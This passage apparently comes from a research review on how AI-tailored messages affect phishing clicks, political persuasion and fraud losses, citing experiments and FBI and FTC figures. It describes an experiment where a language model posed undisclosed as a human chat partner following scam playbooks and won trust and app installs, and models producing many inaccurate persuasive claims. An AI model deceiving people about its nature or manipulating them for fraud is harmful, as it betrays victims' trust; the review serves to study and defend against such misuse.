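When the model had only a person's workplace, 31.9 per cent of people said they would open the link. The share was 36.4 per cent when the model also had the person's name and job title, 36.3 per cent with job responsibilities added, and 43.0 per cent with a coworker's name and a shared project as well. Only the 43.0 per cent figure differed clearly from the workplace-only figure. Average ratings of how convincing the emails were rose by less than 8 points on a 100-point scale.

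These percentages do not predict real clicks, because the participants knew that every email was simulated phishing and no link worked. The differences between levels are more informative, since each person rated emails at all four. But those differences may overstate what an attacker could achieve, because the participants had typed in the details themselves. Someone searching the web would often have had to guess the coworker and the project.

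The coworker's name seems to have worked mainly when the model invented a sender who mentioned the coworker in passing. Participants said they would open the link in 47.3 per cent of these 300 emails. The other 58 emails at the highest level came from a department or from a person who did not mention the coworker. The published percentages imply that participants said they would open the link in only 12 of these (21 per cent), a lower rate than for emails that used only the name of the workplace. The model chose the type of sender, so this was not a randomised comparison, but the difference fits the participants' own explanations.

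Their explanations often concerned whether the email fit how they worked. Some people distrusted emails on familiar topics because they came through the wrong channel, when they would have expected a phone call or looked for the document in Microsoft Teams. Of 62 comments about the channel, 58 were negative. Requests for passwords or sensitive documents also made people suspicious, even when the email's details were accurate. One participant found the tone too white-collar for the people they worked with. A scraped profile contains little about these local habits, which a real colleague would already know.

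Vague details caused problems, as did wrong ones. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found a similar pattern when people judged 35 emails that language models had written from public social media data. Emails that seemed more personal tended to seem less suspicious, with a moderate correlation of −0.49. Seven of the ten most suspicious emails had weak personalisation, compared with two of the ten least suspicious. The correlation cannot show that personal details lowered suspicion, because the more personal emails may also have been better in other ways.

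Tailoring may also make people less likely to report emails whose links they don't open. Among participants in the survey by Francia and colleagues who would not have opened the link, 37 per cent said they would report the least tailored emails and 28 per cent the most tailored. As a share of all responses, reporting fell from about 25 to 16 per cent. Nobody has yet shown this effect in real inboxes, but if people behave this way at work, a tailored campaign would stay undetected for longer, and tailoring would help the attacker more than the difference in clicks suggests.

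### The choice of lure

A lure is the reason an email gives for clicking, such as an expiring password or a job offer. Sending different generic emails to similar people separates the lure's effect from that of individual tailoring. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test on 9,129 employees of a large American university. Each of the three lures had one version written by GPT-4 and one by a communications professional. All the emails appeared to come from inside the university, as they would if an attacker had already taken over an employee's account.

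Overall, GPT-4's emails did only slightly better than the professional's, with 12.2 per cent of recipients clicking compared with 10.9 per cent. The lure mattered far more than who wrote the email. A supervisor's request to enter information about professional development got clicks from 21.5 per cent, an offer of glasses for an upcoming solar eclipse from 8.4 per cent, and an offer of remote work from 4.7 per cent. Wording did matter for the eclipse email, where 10.3 per cent clicked on GPT-4's version and 6.7 per cent on the professional's.

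Half of those who clicked on the supervisor email went on to enter data, compared with 39 per cent for the eclipse email and 23 per cent for the job offer, so the extra clicks did not seem to come from warier people who left at the login form. The supervisor email got 4.6 times as many clicks as the job offer and led ten times as many people to enter data. The same story can evidently raise both the response rate r and the share s of responders who give something away.

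The only tailoring in the supervisor email was the identity of each recipient's boss. An attacker could take that from an organisation chart and insert it automatically, without using a language model or changing the rest of the text. Thirty-four of the deceived employees completed a questionnaire, and they rated the internal address and their confidence in the sender as stronger influences than urgency. Some had discussed professional development with their supervisor that same day.

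The results for supervisors show how much a lure's success depends on its audience. Only 3 of 444 supervisors (0.7 per cent) clicked on the offer of remote work, compared with 5.3 per cent of everyone else. But 13.7 per cent of supervisors clicked on the eclipse email, compared with 8.4 per cent of the staff as a whole. A sender who knew only people's job categories could have used this to send each category a different lure.

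Click rates for generic emails also vary widely between organisations. In *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*, Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025) tested emails written by language models and emails with QR codes on employees of real organisations. Czybik and colleagues classify these emails as generic and report that the study had 36,699 participants and click rates above 30 per cent, particularly in smaller companies. That is higher than the rate for hand-tailored emails in Braunschweig. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) analysed more than 68,000 simulated phishing emails at 36 organisations and also found large differences between industry sectors. Comparing a tailored rate from one organisation with a generic rate from another therefore provides almost no evidence about the effect of tailoring.

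Click rates for generic lures can vary widely even within one organisation. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) ran ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months with more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health. Of two lures that required no knowledge of the individual, a request to update an Outlook password got clicks from 1.8 per cent of recipients, and a supposed change to the vacation policy got clicks from 30.8 per cent.

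*Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) reports the experiment that came closest to varying a single personal detail. The researchers identified students' friends from social networking sites and sent emails that appeared to come from a friend. Of the students who received these emails, 72 per cent entered their university login details on a fake page, compared with 16 per cent of those who got a similar email from a stranger at the same university. To personalise the emails, the software needed only a list of who knew whom. Today, checks on forged sender addresses would make the same trick harder unless the attacker controlled the friend's account.

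The next table gives the click rates for these comparisons, except for *Social Phishing*, where the figures count people who entered login details.

| What changed | Experiment | Lower rate | Higher rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional writer or GPT-4 | Bethany and colleagues | 10.9% | 12.2% | 1.1 |
| Generic or AI-tailored, matched recipients | Czybik and colleagues | 5.9% | 10.4% | 1.8 |
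| Generic or hand-tailored, matched recipients | Czybik and colleagues | 5.9% | 24.2% | 4.1 |
| Stranger or friend as sender | Jagatic and colleagues | 16% | 72% | 4.5 |
| Job offer or supervisor's request | Bethany and colleagues | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.6 |
| Adapted spam or one expert email | Heiding and colleagues | 12% | 54% | 4.7 |
| Weakest or strongest of ten lures | Ho and colleagues | 1.8% | 30.8% | 17 |

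The choice of lure affected click rates at least as much as tailoring did, and much more than automated tailoring by small models. The 17-fold range exaggerates the difference, because it compares the best and worst of ten emails, while the Braunschweig ratio is an average over thousands. An attacker who already uses a good lure cannot gain another factor of 17 by switching to a different one. But the supervisor's request and the experts' research invitation were each a single text, and both raised click rates about as much as careful hand tailoring did.

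This weakens the case that personal detail makes phishing effective, because a mass sender can also change the lure at no extra cost per message. Tailoring probably helps most when the audience is too mixed for any one story to work. In Braunschweig, the software chose a lure, consisting of a topic and a sender, for each of 3,310 people. Some of its 1.8-fold gain may have come from that choice, and a mass sender who knew only each recipient's department could have achieved part of that gain with a few well-chosen generic emails.

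## Does tailoring make AI arguments more persuasive?

Personal data make a language model only slightly better at changing people's political opinions, according to the largest set of experiments on the question. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults, using 707 political issues. A conversation with a model moved opinion by an average of 8.5 percentage points without personal data, and personal data added less than half a point.

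These experiments isolate the effect of personal data better than most phishing experiments do, because they fix the topic and vary only the information about the reader that the model receives. But they measure changes in opinion, not whether people hand over passwords or money.

### How the models used personal data

Participants first rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements about one issue, and explained their view in writing. They then discussed the issue with a model instructed to move them towards a particular position, and rated the statements again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

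Chance decided whether a participant's conversation made use of personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods:

- In the first experiment, they added the participant's initial rating and written explanation to the model's instructions.
- In the second, they gave models further training on about 9,000 persuasive conversations from the first. Roughly half of these came with the participant's rating and explanation, plus nine other facts such as age, education, party and trust in AI.
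- In the second and third, they trained a reward model, a separate program that predicts how far a reply will shift someone's opinion. The chat model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and the reward model picked one, with access to the personal data in half of the conversations.

Personal data added an average of 0.43 points across the three methods (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), a relative gain of about 5 per cent. No single method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The sample was large enough to rule out both no effect and a large effect, at least for these models, the newest of which date from spring 2025.

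The small gain is surprising, because the models had each person's own reasons for their view, which few campaigns could buy. One explanation is that the models without personal data could also adapt to participants, by asking questions and learning from the answers. The 0.43 points measure what having personal data in advance adds to a conversation that already adapts to the person.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) had a language model rate 4,790 persuasive conversations from 1 to 5 for how directly the chatbot responded to the participant's own claims. Average ratings for the four chatbots ranged from 3.6 to 4.2. Each extra rating point was associated with an additional opinion change of 0.08 on a five-point scale (interval 0.04 to 0.12). This correlation may not be causal, since open-minded participants may have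 given the chatbot more to respond to.

### What made more difference than personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues varied several other things in the same experiments. The next table shows how many points each added to the persuasive effect.

| Change | Points added | 95% interval or P value | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 | 8.5 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | P = 0.003 | 9.8 |
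| Ten times more training computation | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 | 10.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 | 8.3 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | P < 0.001 | 7.3 |
| Conversation instead of one message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 | P < 0.001 | 6.1 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 | P < 0.001 | 8.6 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size and differed mainly in their post-training, the stage after initial training when a developer shapes how a model behaves. That difference affected persuasiveness eight times as much as personal data did.

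The experiments also compared eight sets of instructions for the model. Two of them, moral reframing and deep canvassing, were meant to tailor the argument to the person. Moral reframing ties a position to the audience's values, and deep canvassing starts by drawing out the person's own views. Both persuaded people significantly less than a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The model was most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence.

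This led Hackenburg and colleagues to look at information density, the number of checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38), so personal data were worth about as much as one or two extra claims. Information density accounted for an estimated 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions. It may not have caused all of that variation, because instructions that produce more claims also change conversations in other ways.

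The extra claims were less reliable. Across all the experiments, an automated fact-checker rated 81 per cent of 466,769 claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation and 62 per cent of them were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. This version was also much less accurate overall than its less persuasive predecessor.

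Inaccuracy doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasive effect, if anything, fell slightly. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. In the conversations that combined the most persuasive settings, opinion moved by 15.9 points and 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in an average conversation.

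The advantage of facts and evidence may not hold for newer models. Chen and colleagues tested an information-based instruction on seven models and 19,145 participants, using two American policy issues, and found no overall benefit. In their second experiment, the instruction raised the share of participants who took Claude Sonnet 4.5's side from 17.4 to 20.3 points above the control group. For GPT-5, it lowered the figure from 20.4 to 11.0 points, even though it led the model to cite far more sources and numbers. Two issues are a narrow test compared with 707, but the result casts doubt on the idea that denser information is generally more persuasive. Chen and colleagues did not randomly vary access to personal data, so their study does not test whether the 0.43 figure holds for newer models.

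### A single targeted message

An earlier experiment found no benefit from tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, showed 8,587 Americans one message of about 200 words, or no message, on one of four issues. Microtargeting means shaping a political message to fit an individual or a small group. For the targeted messages, GPT-4 received one to nine facts about the reader, such as age, religion, occupation or party. For the untargeted ones, it was told only to write the most persuasive message it could.

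Targeted messages moved opinion by 4.83 points and untargeted ones by 6.20. The difference could be due to chance (P = 0.226), and the P value implies a confidence interval of roughly −3.6 to +0.8 points for the effect of targeting. The effect of +0.43 points in the other set of experiments falls within that interval, so the two sets of results conflict less than the descriptions "no advantage" and "a significant advantage" suggest. Each additional personal fact added 0.13 points, which could also be due to chance.

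On two issues, the targeted messages were significantly less persuasive than the untargeted ones. Support for sanctions on China rose 7.3 points after a targeted message and 11.9 after an untargeted one. On NATO, the increases were 5.6 and 8.4 points. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes about groups, or that the best argument on these issues depended little on who was reading.

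### The experiments that favour tailoring

The most often cited result on the other side comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 Americans debated a social or political question for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

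When GPT-4 had personal data about participants, the odds that they ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 per cent higher (interval 26.0 to 160.7) than when they debated a human without that data. Put another way, GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater in 64.4 per cent of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. Both figures combine the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human with the effect of the personal data.

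The relevant comparison is with GPT-4 without the facts. The original article reported a significant advantage for tailoring, with a P value of 0.04, because of a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), published in September, gives the advantage as 48.7 per cent higher odds, with an interval from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent and a P value of 0.07. Converted in the same way as the 64.4 per cent, that is a win rate of about 60 per cent, with an interval of 49 to 69 per cent. There were only 150 debates of each type, too few to distinguish a large benefit from none. Since the significant result has been withdrawn, the 2025 article is not proof that personal data make AI more persuasive.

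The best evidence for tailoring comes from advertising. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports a series of studies with 1,788 participants in total. ChatGPT or its predecessor GPT-3 wrote the messages to suit particular personality traits, moral values or political leanings. Of the 33 effects tested, 20 were significant and in the expected direction. But most of the studies compared messages written for different kinds of people, such as an iPhone advert for extraverts and one for introverts. Extraverts might prefer the first because it appeals to them or because the second puts them off.

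Only the last study included a generic advert. ChatGPT wrote an advert for each of 297 people based on their most pronounced personality trait, which the researchers knew from earlier surveys. For a weekend in Rome, people rated the tailored advert 0.31 standard deviations more effective than a generic one (interval 0.08 to 0.53) and said they would pay $117 more, though that interval only just excluded zero. For Nike trainers, neither difference was significant.

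The generic adverts were a weak comparison. ChatGPT wrote five for each product from a one-line request, and each participant saw one at random. Nobody had picked the best of the five or asked for the most persuasive advert possible, as Hackenburg and Margetts did for their untargeted messages. In the examples Matz and colleagues published, the tailored Rome adverts are also longer than the generic one. The $117 is a stated intention, because nobody bought anything.

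### Why the results differ

The next table includes only comparisons between tailored and generic material from the same kind of model.

| Experiment | Format | Personal data | Effect of tailoring | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Political conversation | Own views, plus demographic and political facts | +0.43 points | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One political message | 1 to 9 demographic and political facts | −1.37 points | About −3.6 to 0.8 |
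| Salvi and colleagues | Debate | 6 demographic and political facts | +48.7% in odds | −2.9% to 127.6% |
| Matz and colleagues, Rome | One advert | Personality trait | +0.31 standard deviations | 0.08 to 0.53 |
| Matz and colleagues, trainers | One advert | Personality trait | +0.12 standard deviations | −0.11 to 0.35 |

How much tailoring helps probably depends more on the quality of the generic message than on the format. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, cites several studies in which a strong generic message persuaded people nearly as well as a personalised one. Format does not explain the differences between studies, since tailoring had a small effect in the large conversation study, no clear effect with a single political message, and a moderate effect with a single advert for Rome.

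Tailoring can only help if the most persuasive message differs from person to person. Suppose argument A moves older people by 10 points and younger people by 6, and argument B does the reverse. If the groups are the same size, sending everyone the same argument shifts opinion by 8 points on average, while matching the argument to the group shifts it by 10. Suppose instead that A moves older people by 10 points and younger people by 8, while B moves them by 7 and 6. The groups still respond differently, but tailoring adds nothing because A is more persuasive for both.

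A trip to Rome can mean nightlife to one person and museums to another, which gives an advertiser more ways to tailor the message. Trainers offer less variety, which Matz and colleagues suggest is one reason for their weaker result. Political arguments seem closer to trainers in this respect. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their small effect as support for theories in which people respond to the same message in broadly similar ways.

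Tailoring a message to wrong facts about the reader can make it less persuasive than a generic one. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, such messages moved opinion by only 3.12 points, about half as much as untargeted ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.016). *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found a similar effect in appeals for charitable donations. Falsely personalised appeals did worse than generic ones in both of its studies, while correctly personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one.

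If a correct detail adds g points and a wrong one subtracts c, tailoring raises the average only when the share of wrong details is below g / (g + c). With a gain of 0.43 from the large conversation study and a loss of 3.08 from the single-message study, the limit is about 12 per cent. This is a rough guide because the two figures come from different settings, but it suggests that when the gain is small, a sender needs very accurate data to benefit.

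No meta-analysis has settled whether tailoring makes AI arguments more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 7 studies with 17,422 participants, but it compared language models with human persuaders, which is a different question. In November 2026, the literature review in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) still cited both positive findings on personalisation and large studies that found little added value.

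### When a small shift matters

Hackenburg and colleagues note that even an effect of about half a point can matter at scale. Suppose ten million people had one of these conversations, and each point of average movement meant that 1 per cent of them changed sides. The conversations would persuade 850,000 people to change sides without using personal data, and another 43,000 if they used it. In the first experiment, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month. If the extra effect of personal data faded at the same rate, about 15,000 to 18,000 of the additional people would still be persuaded, enough to decide a close election.

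This calculation rests on assumptions that favour the persuader. People can shift their ratings on a 100-point scale without changing their vote, and the participants were paid to take part. Outside an experiment, few people would spend nine minutes discussing policy with a chatbot. If one in a hundred of the ten million did, using personal data would persuade an extra 430 people at first, and fewer than 200 of them would still be persuaded after a month.

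As in the harm equation, reach can replace tailoring, and an audience 5 per cent larger makes up for the lack of personal data. A larger audience can even make up for the much bigger advantage of conversation. GPT-4o's single message moved opinion by 6.1 points and its conversations by about 9, so the message would have the same total effect if 1.5 times as many people read it. Reading 200 words takes about a minute, and finding that many more readers may well be easier than finding people willing to talk. Tailoring becomes more valuable once a campaign has reached everyone it can, because it can then gain more only by increasing its effect on each person.

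An average also doesn't show how much each person moved. An average shift of 0.43 points could mean that everybody moved by 0.43, or that one person in a hundred moved by 43 and the rest didn't move. The two are equivalent for an opinion poll, but the second is far better for a fraudster, because a scam earns nothing from people who become only slightly more inclined to pay.

### Why fraud may be different

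The persuasion experiments and spear phishing use personal data for different purposes. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 not to mention the reader's personal data, and Matz and colleagues told ChatGPT not to mention personality traits, so the data could affect only the choice and wording of the argument. Spear phishing messages usually include personal details openly, because those details make a false sender believable.

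A detail does this if genuine senders are much more likely to know it than impostors. In odds form, Bayes' rule (the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence) is:

odds that the email is genuine after seeing the detail = odds before × P(detail | genuine) / P(detail | fake)

In an invented example, an employee thinks an email is equally likely to be real or fake, so the odds are 1 to 1. Half of real emails of this kind mention a project the employee is working on, and one fake in 50 does. When the employee sees the project's name, the odds that the email is real rise to 25 to 1. Mentioning the employee's age or political party would hardly change the odds, because those details don't indicate who wrote the email. Tailoring an argument about the minimum wage to those details also doesn't make the argument any more true.

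This reasoning also implies that tailoring could become less useful as it spreads. If automated tools put a project's name into a quarter of all fakes, the same detail would raise the odds to only 2 to 1. Phishers would then gain less from using it if people noticed the change and adjusted, which they might be slow to do.

The phishing evidence fits the idea that details about relationships help most. A friend's name as the sender made a much bigger difference in *Social Phishing* than academic interests did in Braunschweig, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to test the idea properly. A direct test would compare the same request sent with either a colleague's name or an equally personal fact that reveals nothing about the sender.

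Another reason not to apply the small effect to phishing is that participants in a persuasion experiment read the message because that is their task. In the harm equation, this sets the response rate r close to 1, so the experiment measures something like s, the share of responders who are then persuaded. Most people who receive a phishing email never respond, and tailoring may work mainly by getting more of them to do so. An effect of 0.43 points on the opinions of people who are already paying attention therefore doesn't limit how much a familiar name can raise r.

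The pretexts used in fraud also work much better on some people than on others. A false alert from one bank means little to another bank's customers, and a fake delivery notice works best on people who are expecting a parcel. This is similar to when different groups need different arguments, so tailoring can help more than it does in politics. Much of that benefit requires just one fact, such as the name of the person's bank.

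Some of the persuasion findings probably carry over to deception. Wrong details reduced the effect of political messages and donation appeals, and participants in the survey by Francia and colleagues gave wrong details as a reason for distrusting simulated phishing. Studies in both fields need to compare tailored messages with strong generic ones. In both, what people say about a message can also differ from how much they pay. *Sensed but Not Told* describes experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed trust and empathy without consistently changing donations. A tailored message that makes a sender seem more trustworthy therefore won't necessarily bring in more money.

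The political experiments most closely resemble frauds that depend on an argument, such as a fake investment. The victim has to believe that the returns are real, and a chatbot that can produce 25 plausible claims in one conversation may be good at convincing them even if it knows little about them. The claims' lower accuracy matters little to a fraudster unless the victim checks them. But the experiments only asked people for an opinion, and someone about to transfer their savings has far more reason to check.

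## After the click: conversation and loss per victim

Reported losses differ far more between types of online fraud than click rates differ between phishing emails. In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, the average loss per complaint was about $1,130 for phishing and $123,000, or 109 times as much, for business email compromise, in which a fraudster takes over or imitates a business contact's email account to redirect a payment. The best of the ten lures that Ho and colleagues tested got 17 times as many clicks as the worst, and AI tailoring in Braunschweig multiplied clicks by about 1.8.

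The figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime from the public. The last column of the table is losses divided by complaints.

| Type of crime, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Mean loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
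| Tech or customer support fraud | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122 million | $1,370 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,130 |
| All types, including others | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,700 |

Phishing made up 19 per cent of complaints but 1 per cent of losses, while investment fraud made up 7 per cent of complaints and 41 per cent of losses.

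The two most expensive types of fraud usually begin in opposite ways. Business email compromise depends on knowing who is about to pay whom. In one case from March 2025, an older person in Missouri was buying a property when an email that seemed to come from the title company gave bank details for a payment of more than $1.3 million. The buyer already intended to pay, so the fraudsters only had to persuade them to send the money to a different account. Investment fraud often begins with a message to a stranger, and the persuasion comes later. A large average loss therefore doesn't show that the first message was tailored.

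### What counts as phishing

The FBI gives each complaint only one crime type. Its analysts review complaints when they think it appropriate, and can set both the type and the amount lost. The FBI defines phishing and spoofing as unsolicited emails, texts and calls, supposedly from a legitimate company, requesting personal, financial or login details. The definition doesn't cover what the thief does with those details. If a thief uses a stolen password to empty a bank account, the complaint may be recorded under identity theft or another crime that followed the phishing.

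Losses from account takeover show that this happens on a large scale. The FBI received about 4,700 account takeover complaints in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million, and its public warning describes criminals who pose as a bank's support staff. Losses for the whole phishing category were only $215.8 million, so at least $143.9 million of the takeover losses must have been recorded under other crime types.

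Three cases from a report on older consumers by the FTC (2025), the US consumer-protection agency, show how a generic message can lead to a large loss. One person received an email about a Norton antivirus subscription, with a number to call about any concerns. The people who answered took over the caller's account and wired out $50,000. A pop-up about a computer problem led another person to wire $49,500, and a fake email from the FTC itself led a third to wire $75,000. Banks froze the full amount each time because the victims reported quickly. As the FTC describes them, none of these openings required research on the recipient, and the money was wired after the victim called and spoke to someone.

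Counting such losses as phishing losses would narrow the gap but not close it. If phishing caused every complaint of identity theft, personal data breach, and card or cheque fraud, its mean loss would rise to about $6,500 per complaint, and business email compromise would still cost 19 times as much. This assumption attributes too many complaints to phishing, since many data breaches start in other ways. But it also leaves out tech support fraud and business email compromise, both of which can begin with a phishing email.

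The column's mean loss per complaint also mixes L, the loss per victim in the harm equation, with s, the share of responders who lose something. Many people who report a phishing email have probably recognised it and lost nothing, whereas someone who reports investment fraud has usually lost money.

The ratio is also unstable over time. The mean loss per phishing complaint was $63 in 2023, $362 in 2024 and $1,127 in 2025, while the mean for business email compromise stayed between $123,000 and $137,000, so the ratio fell from about 2,200 to 109. Changes in who reports phishing, and in how the FBI classifies the reports, seem a better explanation than an 18-fold rise in the damage to each victim, which is unlikely. Among people over 60, the mean phishing loss stayed between about $870 and $1,600, even though their complaints rose from 2,856 to 48,064. The order of the categories is more reliable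 than the size of the gap, because phishing had a far lower mean loss in all three years.

### Very large losses and missing reports

A few very large losses can pull the mean far above what most victims lose. Complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency had a mean loss of $62,604 in 2025, and about one in ten involved more than $100,000. The FTC told a congressional committee that such losses largely explain why reported fraud has grown since 2020, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. The mean is still the right figure for calculating total harm, but not for describing a typical victim's loss.

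Some of the variation in losses depends more on victims' savings than on the deception. Investment fraud cost complainants in their twenties an average of $26,700 and those over 60 an average of $207,900. Both groups reported the same type of crime, so the nearly eightfold difference is probably due mainly to how much money they had. Likewise, business email compromise is expensive partly because businesses make large payments.

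Many victims never report. Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) puts the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2024 at $119 billion or more, compared with $16.6 billion reported to the FBI. The federation's estimate for 2025 is $148.2 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both this estimate and the one for losses involving cryptocurrency are about 7.1 times the reported figures. An estimate that scales every category by the same factor cannot show whether some crimes are reported less often than others.

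The ratio of true to reported losses is also uncertain. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*, people over 60 reported losing about $2.4 billion in 2024, while the FTC's estimates of the true cost range from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion. The true figure could therefore be 4 to 34 times the reported one.

Under-reporting would have to be extremely uneven to change the ranking of the categories by total loss. Reported losses from investment fraud are 40 times those from phishing, so the true totals would be equal only if the factor by which reports understate losses were 40 times as large for phishing. People who lose $50 may well be less likely to file a complaint than people who lose their savings. But large losses go unreported too, sometimes because the victim hasn't noticed yet. Of the 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud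 the FBI contacted in 2025, 78 per cent did not know they were being defrauded.

These figures are good evidence that what happens after the first response has a large effect on harm. Because the categories do not separate tailored openings from generic ones, the figures cannot show how much tailoring the first message adds to harm.

### How a long investment scam works

Cryptocurrency investment fraud accounted for $7.2 billion of reported losses in 2025, more than any other kind of online crime. Many of these scams combine a false friendship or romance with a fake investment. Researchers call this romance-baiting, and many older sources call it pig butchering. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in these scams, most of them trafficking survivors. They divide the scam into three stages: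 hook, line and sinker.

Workers make first contact by sending large numbers of short messages, such as a text that seems to have reached the wrong number. Most recipients ignore them. *Victim as a Service* (2025) notes that the people who do reply are probably more vulnerable than average. By replying, they identify themselves, so the sender doesn't have to look for them. Workers then ask about each person's job, family, daily schedule and investment experience, and a team decides whether to continue, dropping people who have little money, reply rarely or remain doubtful.

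In the second stage, called the line, a worker chats with the victim every day for weeks or months. The worker plays an invented character, usually attractive and well off, who shares the victim's interests and only gradually mentions investing. The worker personalises these messages with details from the victim's replies.

Senior staff take over when the victim starts to pay, a stage called the sinker. Some fraudsters never ask for money and instead wait for the victim to ask to invest too. The victim sends money to a fake trading platform that displays large profits. Early on, victims can often withdraw some money, which makes the investment look genuine, as Acharya and Holz (2024) explain in *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams*. When victims try to withdraw larger sums, the fraudsters demand taxes and fees through the platform, and eventually they disappear.

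Some telephone investment scams divide the work in a similar way. Qurium's *The Milking* draws on a leak that included more than 20,000 hours of calls between victims and call-centre agents. In these operations, people first apply to join a supposed investment opportunity, and a separate department then enrols them.

Reach and tailoring do different jobs in such a scam. Reach supplies people who might pay, and individual conversation gets them to do so. But staff can hold only a limited number of conversations at once, and with that limit included, the number of victims is roughly:

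victims = min(N × d × r × q, C) × s

N, d, r and s mean the same as in the harm equation. The new terms are q, the share of responders worth pursuing, and C, the number of conversations the staff have time for.

In an invented example, a gang sends 100,000 messages and gets 1,000 replies, of which 200 seem worth pursuing. Its staff can manage only 50 conversations. If one in ten of these leads to a loss of $118,500, the gang takes $592,500 from five victims. Sending twice as many messages would produce 400 replies worth pursuing but still only 50 conversations, so it would help only by letting the staff be more selective. Doubling the staff would allow 100 conversations and, at the same success rate, double the takings.

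If the gang had sent only 10,000 messages, the result would be reversed. It would have 20 promising people and time for 50, so sending more messages would help but adding staff would not. The whole loss can't be attributed to either reach or tailoring alone, because few people would send $118,500 in reply to a wrong-number text, but the conversation could not begin without that text.

### A trial of AI conversation

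Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a language model could carry out the second stage. They recruited volunteers through a university community and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Of the 32 who enrolled, 22 finished. Each participant chatted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each.

The participants didn't know that one partner was a language model. That partner ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, with extra software that made its timing and style resemble a person's. The human partners were university recruits who had six hours of training. Both the model and the humans followed plans based on real scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversations platonic.

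Participants trusted the AI more than the human (P = 0.007 for the overall score). The difference was clear for emotional trust (P = 0.004) and less so for perceived reliability (P = 0.076). Participants also sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the AI. Some described it as a good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive". Much of its advantage may have come from being attentive and available, which would help a real scammer too.

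On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 participants, 46 per cent (about 10 people) did so for the AI and 18 per cent (about 4 people) did so for the human.

Gressel and colleagues call the difference in compliance significant, but it is less certain than the difference in trust. Because every participant met both partners, the comparison depends on those who agreed to only one of the two requests. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, an exact test gives a P value of 0.03. With any smaller overlap, the P value is between 0.07 and 0.18.

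The two requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle app, and the AI recommended a productivity app that it had first mentioned two days earlier in a story about helping a friend. Some people may simply have found the productivity app more useful.

*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) nevertheless calls the result "direct empirical evidence that generative AI already outperforms human operators". The human partners were not professional fraudsters. Gressel and colleagues point out that the partners lacked the months of practice that real scam workers have and faced no threats if they failed. The trial shows that a 2025 model could keep up a false identity for a week and win real trust, but not that it did this better than an experienced scammer would.

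The trial also leaves out the beginning and end of the scam. Participants had agreed to chat every day, so it could not measure how many strangers would have answered the AI's first message. Nobody had to send money, so the 46 per cent figure does not estimate how many people would pay. The trial may also understate the risk, because participants were probably more used to digital technology than many real victims, and a real scam can last much longer than a week.

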